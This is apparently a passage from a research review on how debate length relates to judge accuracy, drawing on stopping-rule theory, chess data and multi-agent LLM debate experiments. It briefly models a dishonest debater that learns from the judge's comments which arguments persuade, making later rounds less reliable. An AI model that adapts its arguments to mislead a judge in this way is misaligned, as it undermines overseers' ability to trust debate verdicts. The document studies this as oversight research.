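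A small invented example makes this concrete. Each round produces one hint, which points to the right answer 75% of the time, independently of the other hints. The judge starts at 50%, moves to 75% after the first hint, and stops at 90% if the second agrees with it. If the second hint disagrees, the judge is back at 50% and carries on. (This is a simple case of the sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding when to stop collecting data.)

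Two hints in a row are both right with probability 9/16 and both wrong with probability 1/16, so 90% of the debates that end after two rounds end in the right answer. In the remaining 6/16, one hint is right and the other wrong, and the debate starts again from 50%. Debates that end after four or six rounds are therefore also right 90% of the time. If the experimenter fixed the length instead, accuracy would rise from 75% after one round to 84% after three and 90% after five.

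A calibrated judge's fixed-length curve can never fall, because another round changes their verdict only when it makes the other answer the more likely one. But their ending-length curve can have any slope, since it plots the average credence at which they stop in each round.

In an actual debate, a judge will seldom stop at exactly c. One round of the debate about Pashkov moved the judge from 60% to 99%, well past most thresholds. If early rounds tend to move the judge's credence more than later ones, short debates will end at higher credences, and the accuracy curve will slope down even though the judge applies the same threshold throughout.

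### What tilts the curve

Accuracy falls with length most directly when judges lower their confidence threshold as the debate goes on. If a calibrated judge stops at 90% after one round, 80% after two and 70% after three, accuracy by length will be 90%, 80% and 70%. Fatigue is one reason to lower the threshold, but there is also a good statistical reason. In *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2024) analyses a decision maker who knows how informative the evidence will be and loses the same amount for each unit of time. The best strategy is to stop at the same two credences however long it takes. But debate judges don't know in advance how informative the next round will be. If they are still undecided after four rounds, the question is probably hard and a fifth round will probably teach them little, so they have reason to settle for less confidence.

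Overconfidence on hard questions also makes accuracy fall with length, and an ordinary calibration check can miss it. Suppose the judge always stops when it states 90% confidence, but is right on 97% of easy questions and 83% of hard ones. With the mix of questions from the first example, accuracy is 95% for debates that end after one round, 90% for those that end after two and 85% for those that end after three. Over all debates the judge is right 90% of the time, so a calibration plot that combines every length would look perfect.

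The effect of judges giving up depends on when they do it. Gonçalves finds that as a problem gets harder, accuracy always falls, but decision time first rises and then falls. People answer very easy problems quickly because the answer soon becomes clear, and very hard ones quickly because finding the answer would take too much effort. A similar pattern appears when people try to earn as many rewards as possible in a fixed time. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) describes a model of that task in which decisions take longest when accuracy is roughly 80%.

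Hopeless questions can therefore end up among the shortest debates. Suppose a fifth of all questions are so hard that the judge is right half the time at any length and gives up after one round. The other four-fifths are the easy and hard questions from the first example. Accuracy among one-round debates then drops from 85% to 70%, while accuracy at two and three rounds stays at 78% and 72%. Accuracy now peaks at two rounds, although it would still rise with every round if the length were fixed. Gonçalves concludes that decision time alone is an unreliable measure of how hard a problem is, and suggests offering a small extra payment for one of the answers instead. The payment should change more choices when the problem is hard, because people are less sure which answer is better.

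A cap on the number of rounds lowers accuracy at the last permitted round, because that round includes both debates that reached the threshold and debates that ran out of time. In the example with hints, suppose the limit is four rounds. Of the debates that reach round four, 62.5% end with the judge 90% confident, and the rest end in a tie that the judge settles by guessing. Accuracy is therefore 75% for debates that end at round four, compared with 90% for those that end at round two. If the judge knows about the limit, accuracy could start to fall earlier. Karşılar and colleagues explain that when late answers earn nothing, the best strategy is to lower the threshold as the deadline approaches, because even a guess is right half the time.

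Differences between judges can instead make accuracy rise with length, even if each judge's own accuracy is the same at every length. If some judges demand 95% credence and others stop at 70%, the demanding ones will tend to produce both the longer debates and the more accurate verdicts. Variation in where people start also matters. According to *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, it tends to produce fast errors, because most errors come from people who started close to the wrong answer. In debates, this would lower accuracy at short lengths when judges arrive with opinions of their own. It should have mattered little in the New York experiment, where nearly all judges began close to 50%.

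### Drift and boundaries

Psychologists have long studied these effects in quick decisions, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. A standard account is the drift-diffusion model, in which the evidence x starts at zero and changes according to

dx = δ dt + σ dW.

The drift δ is the average speed at which the evidence x moves towards the right answer, and σ dW is random noise. Easy questions have a high drift relative to the noise. The person stops when x reaches b, the boundary for the right answer, or −b, the boundary for the wrong one. The size of b is how much evidence the person demands, and it can change over time.

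If an experimenter chose the stopping time and the person picked whichever answer the evidence favoured, accuracy would rise with time. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) show this in the working paper *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*. The drift in the evidence grows in proportion to t and the noise only in proportion to √t, so the evidence is increasingly likely to favour the correct answer. The same holds if the stopping time is random but unrelated to the evidence.

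The result changes when the decision-maker stops as soon as the evidence reaches a boundary. In the published version, *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018), Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki prove that, at a given difficulty, accuracy rises with decision time exactly when the boundary rises, falls exactly when it falls, and stays flat exactly when it is constant. The slope of that accuracy curve therefore shows only which way the boundary moves.

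The proof begins with someone who stops at time t, when the evidence must be at either b(t) or −b(t). Without boundaries, x would have a normal distribution at that time, with mean δt and variance σ²t. The odds of b(t) against −b(t) are therefore

exp(−(b(t) − δt)² / 2σ²t) / exp(−(b(t) + δt)² / 2σ²t) = exp(2δb(t) / σ²).

Expanding the squares makes every t cancel except the one in b(t). The odds stay the same when we also require that the person has not reached a boundary earlier. Once a path's end point is given, the drift doesn't affect its shape, and every path to b(t) has a mirror image that ends at −b(t). Excluding the paths that crossed a boundary too soon therefore removes the same proportion from both sides.

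With a constant boundary, the model predicts the same accuracy at every stopping time. People who stop later have seen more evidence, but people who stop early do so because their evidence was unusually strong, and the two effects cancel exactly. A person's accuracy would still rise steadily with length if someone else decided when to stop.

### Mixed difficulty

The theorem applies to questions of equal difficulty. When easy and hard questions are mixed, accuracy can fall with decision time even if the boundary stays constant, because slow decisions are more likely to be about hard questions.

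With a boundary of 1 and noise of 1, the formula for the odds gives an accuracy of 1 / (1 + e^(−2δ)) for drift δ. Accuracy is 88% on easy questions with a drift of 1 and 62% on hard questions with a drift of 0.25. The average decision takes 0.76 units of time on easy questions and 0.98 on hard ones. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the ratio of easy to hard questions among decisions that end at time t is about 1.5e^(−0.47t), so easy questions make up most of the early decisions and a shrinking share of later ones.

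| Time | Accuracy of decisions that end at this time | Accuracy if every decision ran until this time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 72% |
| 2 | 72% | 78% |
| 3 | 69% | 81% |

In the second column the person stops at a boundary, and in the third the experimenter sets the time. Both columns have the same questions, the same evidence and the same ability of the person to use it.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove a general version for drifts that are normally distributed around zero. In that case, accuracy falls with time if the boundary is constant, and stays flat only if the boundary rises at a particular rate. This fits the result for calibrated judges. The same amount of evidence justifies less confidence when it took longer to accumulate, because slow progress suggests a hard question. A judge who always stops at 90% credence would therefore have to demand more evidence as the debate went on.

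They also work out the best stopping rule for someone who does not know the difficulty in advance and loses a fixed amount of value per unit of time spent deciding. The difference in estimated value that this person requires before stopping shrinks towards zero over time. If the person's initial beliefs about the problems are correct, accuracy averaged over many problems never rises with decision time. If the loss per unit of time can vary in any way, almost any pattern in the required difference can be optimal, so falling accuracy alone does not show whether a judge is stopping well or badly.

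Karşılar and colleagues tested whether people lower their threshold as a deadline approaches. Ten people judged the direction of moving dots with no deadline, a one-second deadline and a 0.8-second deadline. Accuracy declined slightly with response time but stayed well above chance near the deadline. A model whose drift varied from trial to trial explained the decline without a change in threshold during a trial. The researchers suspect that such short decisions leave no time to adjust the threshold, but a debate lasting days would leave enough.

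Variation in difficulty may not explain every decline, however. In *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026) analysed data from 132 people who each completed 20 sessions of a word-recognition task. When people failed to recognise a word they had studied, they answered on average 253 milliseconds more slowly than when they recognised it. The researchers tried to explain differences in drift using brain recordings and properties of each trial, such as how common the word was and how long ago the person had studied it. These measures predicted a large part of the differences, but the model still needed almost as much random variation as before. Sun and colleagues concluded that something else was also producing the slow errors. Possible causes include falling thresholds and noise that grows during a decision. Similarly, a decline in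 accuracy that remains after an experimenter adjusts for measured question difficulty may have a different cause.

### Evidence from chess

The laboratory tasks take about a second, whereas debates involve long, complicated reasoning. Professional chess is a closer comparison in this respect. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) analyzes 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games played between 2014 and 2017. Every player was rated at least 2,500, the rating required for the grandmaster title. Each player had at least two hours in total and decided how to divide that time among the moves.

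The researchers used the chess program Stockfish 14, which is much stronger than any human player, to find the best move in each position. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which are often memorised. Players took 2.7 minutes per move on average and chose the program's preferred move 56.5% of the time.

Each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.27-point lower chance of playing the best move. The estimate compares moves by the same player in the same game, so it isn't caused by weaker players thinking for longer. The decline shrank to 1.64 points per minute when Sunde and colleagues allowed for the time left on the clock and two measures of difficulty: how many positions the program had to search and how much better the best move was than the second best.

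Players also behaved much as the stopping models predict. They thought longer when the position was complex, when the two best moves were close in value, and when they had more time left. Players with ten more minutes on the clock thought for about one minute longer.

The decline does not mean that thinking makes chess players worse. Sunde and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which players with more time performed better. In their own data, having more time left went with slightly better moves once they allowed for difficulty and the time spent on the move, although it went with slightly worse moves before those adjustments.

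About a quarter of the original decline disappeared when the researchers allowed for time left and difficulty. Some of the remainder may come from aspects of difficulty that a computer's search doesn't capture, such as the player's unfamiliarity with the position. Some may come from players who stop deliberating as soon as they see a strong move. Sunde and colleagues interpret the pattern this way, using the model of Fudenberg and colleagues.

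They also found a steeper decline in more complex positions, and suggested that longer thought may not help there. That inference is doubtful, because players chose how long to think. A player who has spent ten minutes on a complex position without finding the best move is probably facing an especially difficult one. The difference in slope also reversed when the researchers measured how bad a move was instead of whether it was the best.

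### Where debate differs

Debaters can see what the judge asks and adjust what they say next, so the drift in a debate can depend on how the debate is going. The theorem about boundaries doesn't cover that case. A chess position, by contrast, stays the same while the player thinks, and the movement of a cloud of dots doesn't depend on how close the viewer is to a decision.

In the example with hints, the dishonest debater could learn from the judge's comments in the first two rounds which arguments work. Each hint is still right 75% of the time in those rounds, but only 60% of the time from round 3 on. The judge doesn't notice and still stops after two hints in agreement, with a stated credence of 90%. Debates that end after two rounds are right 90% of the time, but those that end after four are right only 69% of the time. The later hints really are less reliable, but the ending-length curve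 exaggerates the problem. With fixed lengths, accuracy would be 75.0% after two rounds and 75.4% after four, so the extra rounds would help very little but do no harm.

The proof about calibrated judges holds regardless of where the evidence comes from, so it still holds if debaters adapt, provided the judge accounts for this and remains calibrated at every length. That condition is hard to meet, because a judge would have to know, for instance, how much less to trust a quotation when the debater has had three rounds to work out what the judge finds convincing.

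Evidence in a debate also arrives less evenly than a steady drift, since one quotation can settle a question after several rounds of weak argument. Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, analyse a model closer to this, where a decision maker such as a juror divides their attention between two sources. Each source may at any moment produce conclusive evidence for one of the two answers. A juror who already leans strongly one way does best to watch for proof that they are wrong. If it appears, they stop and switch to the other answer, which is certainly right. If it doesn't, they grow more confident in their original answer until they stop without proof, and are sometimes wrong. Early decisions are then the most accurate because they are the ones based on proof.

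Jurors who start out more doubtful may do best to keep looking until they find proof, if they lose little by taking longer. They take longer on average but always reach the right answer. In a sample with both kinds of juror, accuracy could therefore rise with length even though it falls among the jurors who began with a strong view. Che and Mierendorff's jurors can choose which source to listen to, whereas the judge of a debate can only ask the debaters for evidence, and a dishonest debater has a strong incentive to hide anything conclusive.

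Adaptation can also make later rounds more useful. If a question from the judge leads the honest debater to the right passage, the drift towards the right answer increases from then on.

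## Automatic stopping rules and samples that change between rounds

Software that ends debates needs an explicit stopping rule, so anyone with the code can check which signal triggers the stop. Most of these rules come from multi-agent debate. They use different signals, but these tend to appear sooner on easy questions than on hard ones.

### Agreement among the models

The simplest signal to stop a debate is agreement among all the models. In *CRAwDAD*, only 148 of 10,112 questions ended without agreement. Most disputes in the hardest class ended in the third round, when the first speaker accepted the opponent's argument. Debate length depended on which model spoke first as well as on difficulty. In the class of middle difficulty, debates ended sooner when Qwen3 spoke first than when DeepSeek-R1 did.

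If debates stop when the models agree, accuracy can fall as debates get longer even if debating has no effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that two models choose between two options, and each gives a fresh, independent answer in every round. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each answer is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones. If the experimenter fixed the number of rounds and settled disagreements with a coin flip, accuracy would be 75% however many rounds there were. If debates stop at agreement, accuracy is 87% among those that end after one round, 80% after two and 75% after three. This happens because the models agree sooner on easy questions, and their agreement on those questions is also more likely to be right.

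Real models read each other's answers, so they can also lead each other to the same wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), accuracy among debates that stopped at agreement before the final round ranged from 67.9% to 94.9%, so early agreement is much more reliable in some cases than in others.

Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, used an agreement rule on a large scale to label search results. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B judged whether a passage supported the answer to a query. The copies started from opposite positions, but either could switch. If they still disagreed after two rounds, human annotators decided.

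Of 116,622 cases, about 104,400 ended in agreement after the first round and another 8,100 after the second, which left 4,056 for people. After the first round, 5% of cases from a set of Google queries were still in dispute, compared with 13% of those from science questions on an online forum. The Google queries made up about 10% of all cases but only 5% of those that reached a second round.

Ban and colleagues also tested different round caps on 700 expert-labelled cases, with another copy of the model settling any remaining disputes. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages, was 90.0% with a cap of one round, 93.3% with two and 93.2% with three. These are three points on the capped curve, and they suggest that a third round isn't worth running.

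The gain from the second round looks almost too large. The 700 cases included 212 relevant and 488 irrelevant passages, so the published figures imply about 34 more correct labels with two rounds than with one. Those extra labels could come only from debates still in dispute after round 1. If about 10% were disputed, as in the full dataset, there were only about 73 such debates, and the second round would have had to raise accuracy among them by over 40 percentage points. Part of the gain probably arose because the model that settled disputes did badly with only one round to go on.

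### Continuing after the models agree

An agreement rule normally hides what would have happened if the stopped debates had continued. Ban and colleagues examined this by continuing 651 cases to round 5 after the two models had agreed in round 1.

| Round | Debates still in agreement | Agreements that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 651 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 628 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 626 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 626 | 5.1% |
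| 5 | 625 | 5.1% |

In the notation of the four curves, this gives Y(2) to Y(5) for debates with K = 1. Running every debate to the cap would give these values for the whole sample. Early agreement was stable, and the error rate was the same after four more rounds, so stopping at the first agreement reduced accuracy very little on this task.

The dip at round 2 may reflect wrong agreements turning into disputes rather than models correcting their mistakes. If the percentages are shares of the debates still in agreement, wrong agreements fell from about 33 to about 24. But 23 debates also fell out of agreement in that round, which could account for the whole drop. By round 3 the number of wrong agreements was back to about 31.

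Ban and colleagues conclude that a second round fixes the easy errors, while further rounds push cases still ambiguous after round 2 towards the wrong answer. In those cases, the models tended to agree that a relevant passage was irrelevant. They base this on a drop in the share of relevant passages that the models recognised, with no similar drop for irrelevant ones. In the experiment with different caps, a third round lowered that share from 96.7% to 95.7%, or about two passages out of 212. With so few cases, the harm is uncertain, but there is little sign of a benefit from going past two rounds.

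### Clear leads and stable verdicts

Other systems track how strongly the debate favours each answer. *SMADE-IE* (2026), a system for extracting information from text, keeps a probability distribution over the candidate answers. It stops the debate when the leading candidate is very probably better than its rival, or when the probabilities hardly change from one round to the next.

Easy cases tend to stop because one candidate has a clear lead. The stability condition stops cases where two candidates mean nearly the same thing and more debate brings no new evidence. As with the human judges, a log that records only the number of rounds mixes debates that were settled with debates that were stuck. Recording which condition stopped each debate would take no extra work and would let a researcher plot the two groups separately.

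### A learned moderator

Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, object that rules based on agreement or stability still rely on hand-picked signals and thresholds. They trained a language model to moderate instead. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the debaters' latest responses, then either starts another round or stops the debate and gives a final answer. Each debate had two debaters and at most five rounds.

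The training data came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The moderator earned a reward for stopping if at least one debater already had the right answer, and for continuing if neither did. It earned a further reward if its own answer was right when it stopped. It didn't have the right answers when it was in use, so it had to learn to recognize from the debate when a debater had solved the problem.

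Training a moderator to stop at a right answer ties debate length to correctness more tightly than any of the other rules. A moderator that learned this perfectly would stop as soon as a right answer appeared, and the debates that reached the round limit would be mostly those where neither debater could find one. Their accuracy would be very low even if each extra round had given the debaters a real chance of success. The untrained moderator used nearly all the available rounds on most questions, whereas the trained one stopped earlier and used more rounds on harder benchmarks.

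Hu and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time, to separate the effect of deciding when to stop from the effect of choosing the final answer. The figures below show accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B as the debaters and the moderator.

| Who stops the debate and who decides | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained moderator does both | 83.8% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% |
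| Three fixed rounds, trained moderator decides | 81.8% | 24.1% | 28.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| Trained moderator stops, majority vote decides | 79.4% | 24.1% | 29.4% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
| Trained moderator stops, untrained judge decides | 80.4% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 66.8% | 62.2% |

When the trained moderator gave the verdict, its own stopping rule beat three fixed rounds by 2 to 10 points. When an untrained judge gave the verdict, the learned stopping rule added 0 to 3.8 points to that judge's score in the standard debate system. How much the stopping rule helps therefore depends heavily on who gives the verdict. One likely reason is that stopping after three rounds makes the moderator rule on some debates it would have continued, which it had little practice doing in training.

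The ablation doesn't show whether additional rounds help. The learned rule could beat three fixed rounds by stopping before the debaters turn a right answer into a wrong one, by giving hard questions a fourth and fifth round, or both. Separating these effects would require measuring accuracy at several fixed lengths with the same moderator deciding.

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better final answers. On 500 MMLU questions, training reduced the number where a debater had given the right answer by the time the debate stopped from 385 to 351, and the number where the moderator still chose wrongly from 77 to 15. But these counts also depend on length, because they include every answer given up to the stop. A longer debate has more chances to produce a right answer and still end on a wrong one. On StrategyQA, where the answer is yes or no, any disagreement between two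 debaters means that one of them has given the right answer. Some of the fall in wrong choices may therefore come from shorter debates rather than better judgment by the moderator.

### A sequential test

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted the sequential probability ratio test, the method behind the earlier example of a judge who collects hints until they reach 90%. The procedure is:

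1. After each round r, a judge model gives a consensus score s_r between 0 and 1 for how closely the debaters' positions agree.
2. The software looks up how likely that score would be in a debate that has converged, f₁(s_r), and in one that hasn't, f₀(s_r). It takes the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive if the score is more typical of convergence.
3. It adds the result to a running total, the cumulative log-likelihood ratio:

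   Λ_R = Σ log[f₁(s_r) / f₀(s_r)], summed over rounds 1 to R.

4. It compares the total with two boundaries, A = log((1 − β)/α) and B = log(β/(1 − α)). If Λ_R reaches A, the debate stops with a finding of consensus. If it falls to B, the debate stops with a finding of no consensus.
5. If the total is still between the boundaries, the debate continues, up to a cap of eight rounds.

Here α is the accepted risk of declaring consensus when there is none, and β is the accepted risk of missing consensus when it exists. Morandi set both to 5%, which puts the boundaries at 2.94 and −2.94. In one of his simulated settings, scores averaged 0.67 in converged debates and 0.37 in the rest. A first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 to the total and ends the debate, as does a first score of 0.20, which subtracts 3.93. A score of 0.65 adds about 1.50, so a debate that starts with two of them reaches the upper boundary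 on the second.

Clear disagreement therefore ends a debate as quickly as clear agreement does, and debates with middling scores run long. When Morandi simulated easy, medium and hard questions, they took 1.54, 2.38 and 4.68 rounds on average, and 14.2% of the hard ones reached the cap. But he defined harder questions as those where the two score distributions overlap more, so he assumed the link between difficulty and length.

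He also simulated a stability rule that stops when the score moves by no more than 0.05 between rounds. It identified convergence only 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. The test was unfair because the simulated scores were independent draws, so any similarity between consecutive scores was coincidental, whereas each round of a real debate responds to the one before.

### Results with real models

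Morandi then ran the test on 200 GSM8K and 200 MMLU questions with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as debaters. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.6 gave the consensus scores. He compared the test with a fixed five-round debate and with a simple majority vote after one round.

| | One-round vote | Five fixed rounds | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
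| GSM8K average rounds | 1 | 5 | 1.01 |
| MMLU accuracy | 94.4% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| MMLU average rounds | 1 | 5 | 7.99 |
| MMLU usable questions | 198 | 195 | 191 |

For these runs, Morandi estimated f₁ from debates that ended in a right answer and f₀ from debates that ended in a wrong one, using 40 separate questions for each benchmark. At the accuracy in the table, 40 MMLU questions would produce about two wrong answers, and 40 GSM8K questions would usually produce one or none, so the estimates of f₀ must rest on very few debates.

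On GSM8K, debate scored 97.0% when the sequential test chose the length and 99.0% when it always ran five rounds. Length can't explain the gap, because nearly every debate under the test ended after one round, and the one-round vote also reached 99.0%. The gap amounts to four questions in 200, which Morandi notes isn't statistically significant.

Hardly any of these sessions were debates, because the software usually stopped before any model had read another's answer. The sequential test used an average of 4.06 model calls per question, enough for only three answers and one consensus score. At most about three of the 200 questions went past round 1, too few to plot accuracy against debate length.

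On MMLU the test failed in the opposite direction, and 99.5% of questions ran to the eight-round cap. Scores in the calibration set averaged 0.93 when the final answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong, because models choosing from a short list of options usually agreed with each other whether they were right or wrong. The scores therefore barely moved the running total towards either boundary.

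Only one of the 191 usable MMLU questions stopped early, so short and long debates can't be compared, but there was also almost no selection by length. In effect, every question was assigned eight rounds, and the result of 94.2% is close to an estimate of the fixed-length curve at round 8. Together with 94.4% at one round and 93.8% at five, this suggests that the fixed-length curve on these questions is roughly flat, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points on each difference.

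*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), a study of how debating models should exchange messages, compared full-length debates with the same debates cut off at round 3, and with two adaptive rules that stop a debate based on the models' answers. The fixed cutoff had the best average accuracy and used the fewest tokens. The adaptive rules did better on some individual tasks but used more tokens. Accuracy at round 3 was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy at rounds 2, 4 and 5, so the case for stopping there is mainly that it saves tokens.

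### Questions that drop out

The number of usable MMLU questions in Morandi's experiment fell from 198 to 195 to 191 as the debates got longer, because the software could not read an answer from some responses. These losses are larger than the differences in accuracy. The reported accuracy curve is flat, but if every lost question counted as wrong, accuracy would fall from 93.5% after one round to 91.5% after five and 90.0% after about eight.

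Lost questions bias a curve much as chosen length does, and they can do so even if the experimenter fixes the number of rounds. Let U_k be 1 if a debate still has a usable verdict at round k and 0 if it doesn't. Then

E[Y(k) | U_k = 1] − E[Y(k)] = P(U_k = 0) × (E[Y(k) | U_k = 1] − E[Y(k) | U_k = 0]).

The bias equals the share of debates dropped, multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the remaining debates and the dropped ones. An unreadable response acts as an unplanned stopping rule, and it adds the most bias when it occurs on hard questions.

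Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, shows how large the effect can be. Seven language models judged whether each of 600 computer programs was correct. They voted blind in round 0, then went through three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. Shu permanently dropped a program as soon as any judge gave an unreadable response, which left 323 programs in round 1, 300 in round 2 and 291 in round 3.

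To test whether the loss was random, Shu compared the blind votes on the lost programs with those on the retained programs. The panel had split 4–3 on 31.1% of the programs lost at round 1 but only 3.7% of those retained. A chi-square test on the full range of vote splits gave p < 0.001. The panel's majority had been right on 70.8% of the lost programs, compared with 92.0% of the retained ones. With 277 of 600 programs lost, the formula gives a bias of 9.8 points before any debate has taken place.

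A researcher who compared all 600 programs at round 0 with the 291 that remained at round 3 would see accuracy rise from 82.2% to 92.4% and might attribute the ten-point gain to the debate. On the 291 programs that were usable throughout, accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs. Unanimity did increase, but the same mistake overstates the increase by about 13 points. In one round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% on the fixed group, and from 25.0% to 93.8% if the starting figure includes the lost programs.

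One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses at round 1. Shu repeated the analysis without it and again found that unanimity jumped in the first round, from 55.4% to 95.3%, so the result did not come from one badly behaved judge. Excluding the model restored few of the contested programs, because the fixed group grew only from 291 to 298. A program that had already dropped out would have had no later rounds to analyse.

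The fixed group gives a fair comparison between rounds only for programs that stay usable to the end, which are the easier ones. It can't give the fixed-length curve for all 600. The panel was right on 269 of the 291 programs that remained at round 3, so accuracy over the full set could be anywhere from 45% to 96%, depending on how the panel would have done on the 309 that were lost.

Shu's results also show that a rule that stops at agreement can accept wrong verdicts. Of the 24 wrong verdicts in the fixed group at round 0, 16 came from split votes. By round 3 there were 22 wrong verdicts, all unanimous, so the rule would have accepted every one. Much of this agreement didn't require debate. In a separate comparison on 280 programs, asking each judge to look again without showing it anyone else's verdict raised unanimity from 43.2% to 83.6%, which was about four-fifths of the increase that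 full debate produced. A change between rounds can therefore come from a second look rather than from anything the other side said.

Debates can drop out of a sample because they end without a majority answer, as well as because their answers are unreadable. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one analysis lost about 15% of questions because no answer had a majority after the debate, while a rival system kept 99.6%. Harder questions were more likely to drop out. To test the effect, the researchers filled in a range of plausible values for the missing questions and recalculated the averages. Their conclusion that debate had not brought the models' reasoning into closer alignment held even in the worst case. A second measure had looked low after debate, but under the worst assumptions it was higher than a comparison system's, at 0.182 versus 0.108 on one dataset.

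Longer debates offer more chances for such losses. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) follows groups of models for twelve rounds and includes only the groups with readable answers at each round, so its curve is based on a changing set of groups. Individual models can also leave a debate. In a system Tillmann describes, each model exits once it has given the same answer twice. By the later rounds, only models that keep changing their answers remain, and their accuracy may differ from that of the original panel even on the same question.

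## What experiments with fixed length have found

An experimenter who runs the same questions at several lengths, and loses none of them along the way, can measure the effect of extra rounds directly. If Y_q(k) is the value of Y(k) for question q, one more round changes accuracy over n questions by

(1/n) Σ [Y_q(k + 1) − Y_q(k)].

When every question is judged at both lengths, differences in difficulty between questions can't produce a difference in accuracy between the lengths. If accuracy falls with the extra round, more verdicts went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The fall may be due to chance or to harm done by the extra round, but it can't be due to harder questions getting longer debates.

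Some experimenters hold a separate debate for each length. Others hold one long debate and take a verdict after every round, which requires fewer debates but misses anything debaters do only when they know they are in the final round.

### One or two turns with human judges

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had human writers and judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the material. Some saw only the story, some saw the story and the quotations, and some saw the arguments as well.

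Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments brought no further improvement. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because the writers had worked independently and so hadn't pointed out the flaws in each other's arguments. They suggested that debate might need several turns to be useful.

Pilot sessions also used time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. The limit made almost no difference, and workers were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. In the main experiment most workers answered before time ran out, so this kind of limit sets a maximum time rather than a fixed length.

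*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, tested a second turn in which ten writers attacked the existing arguments, again with quotations. Sixteen judges, the better half of a pilot group of 32, gave one verdict after the arguments and another after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each verdict and could look at the story. In a comparison condition, judges saw the quotations from both turns but none of the arguments.

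Judges could also abstain. At first, abstaining was the better choice when they were less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% because judges had been too confident. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer, with abstentions counted in the total.

| Condition | First verdict | Second verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and quotations, abstain below 60% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
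| Arguments and quotations, abstain below 75% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Quotations only, abstain below 60% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Quotations only, abstain below 75% | 63.3% | 66.7% |

Counter-arguments account for at most 0.7 points of the 4.1-point gain in the second row, because judges who never saw an argument gained 3.4 points under the same incentive. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily have credited the debate with the gain. The share of wrong answers stayed the same in both conditions, at 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without. The second turn only gave judges who had abstained the confidence to choose, and more quotations and more time with the story did that about as well as a rebuttal.

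Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the second turn, the arguments or the incentive on accuracy among judges who gave an answer. The degrees of freedom in one test imply that it covered 13 judges, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. Its judges also had five minutes to search the story, so they had less need of a debater to find the right passage. This makes the result weak evidence about judges who can't see the source, such as those in the New York University experiment.

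### Up to six rounds with language-model judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, one of the fuller tests from before 2025, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo argue both sides of 400 questions about stories in the QuALITY dataset, for up to six rounds. In each round, a preference model picked the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments for each side. The judges were language models that saw only the debate transcript, not the story. Software had marked the genuine quotations in the transcript.

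Judges did best after one or two rounds. In longer debates, GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate as a judge, while weaker judges got worse, with a significant drop for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These models are old, so their exact scores matter little now. But the experimenters set the lengths in advance, so the drop can't come from some kinds of questions getting longer debates than others. In experiments where judges choose the length, extra rounds may therefore do some real harm, and selection may explain only part of a fall in accuracy.

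Khan and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. One is that weaker judges can't deliberate well over a longer debate. The other is that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive, partly because the honest debater picks poor quotations.

Another of their measurements counts against the second explanation, at least for a strong reader. The preference model, also GPT-4-Turbo, estimated how likely each candidate argument was to win. Its estimates fell from round to round for the wrong side and rose for the right side. Later rounds apparently gave a capable reader better reasons to choose the right answer, yet weaker judges still did worse. They seem to have done worse more because of how they handled a long transcript than because of what the debaters wrote.

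In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive as the judge asked more questions. Khan and colleagues think the judge became less likely to accept whatever the consultant said.

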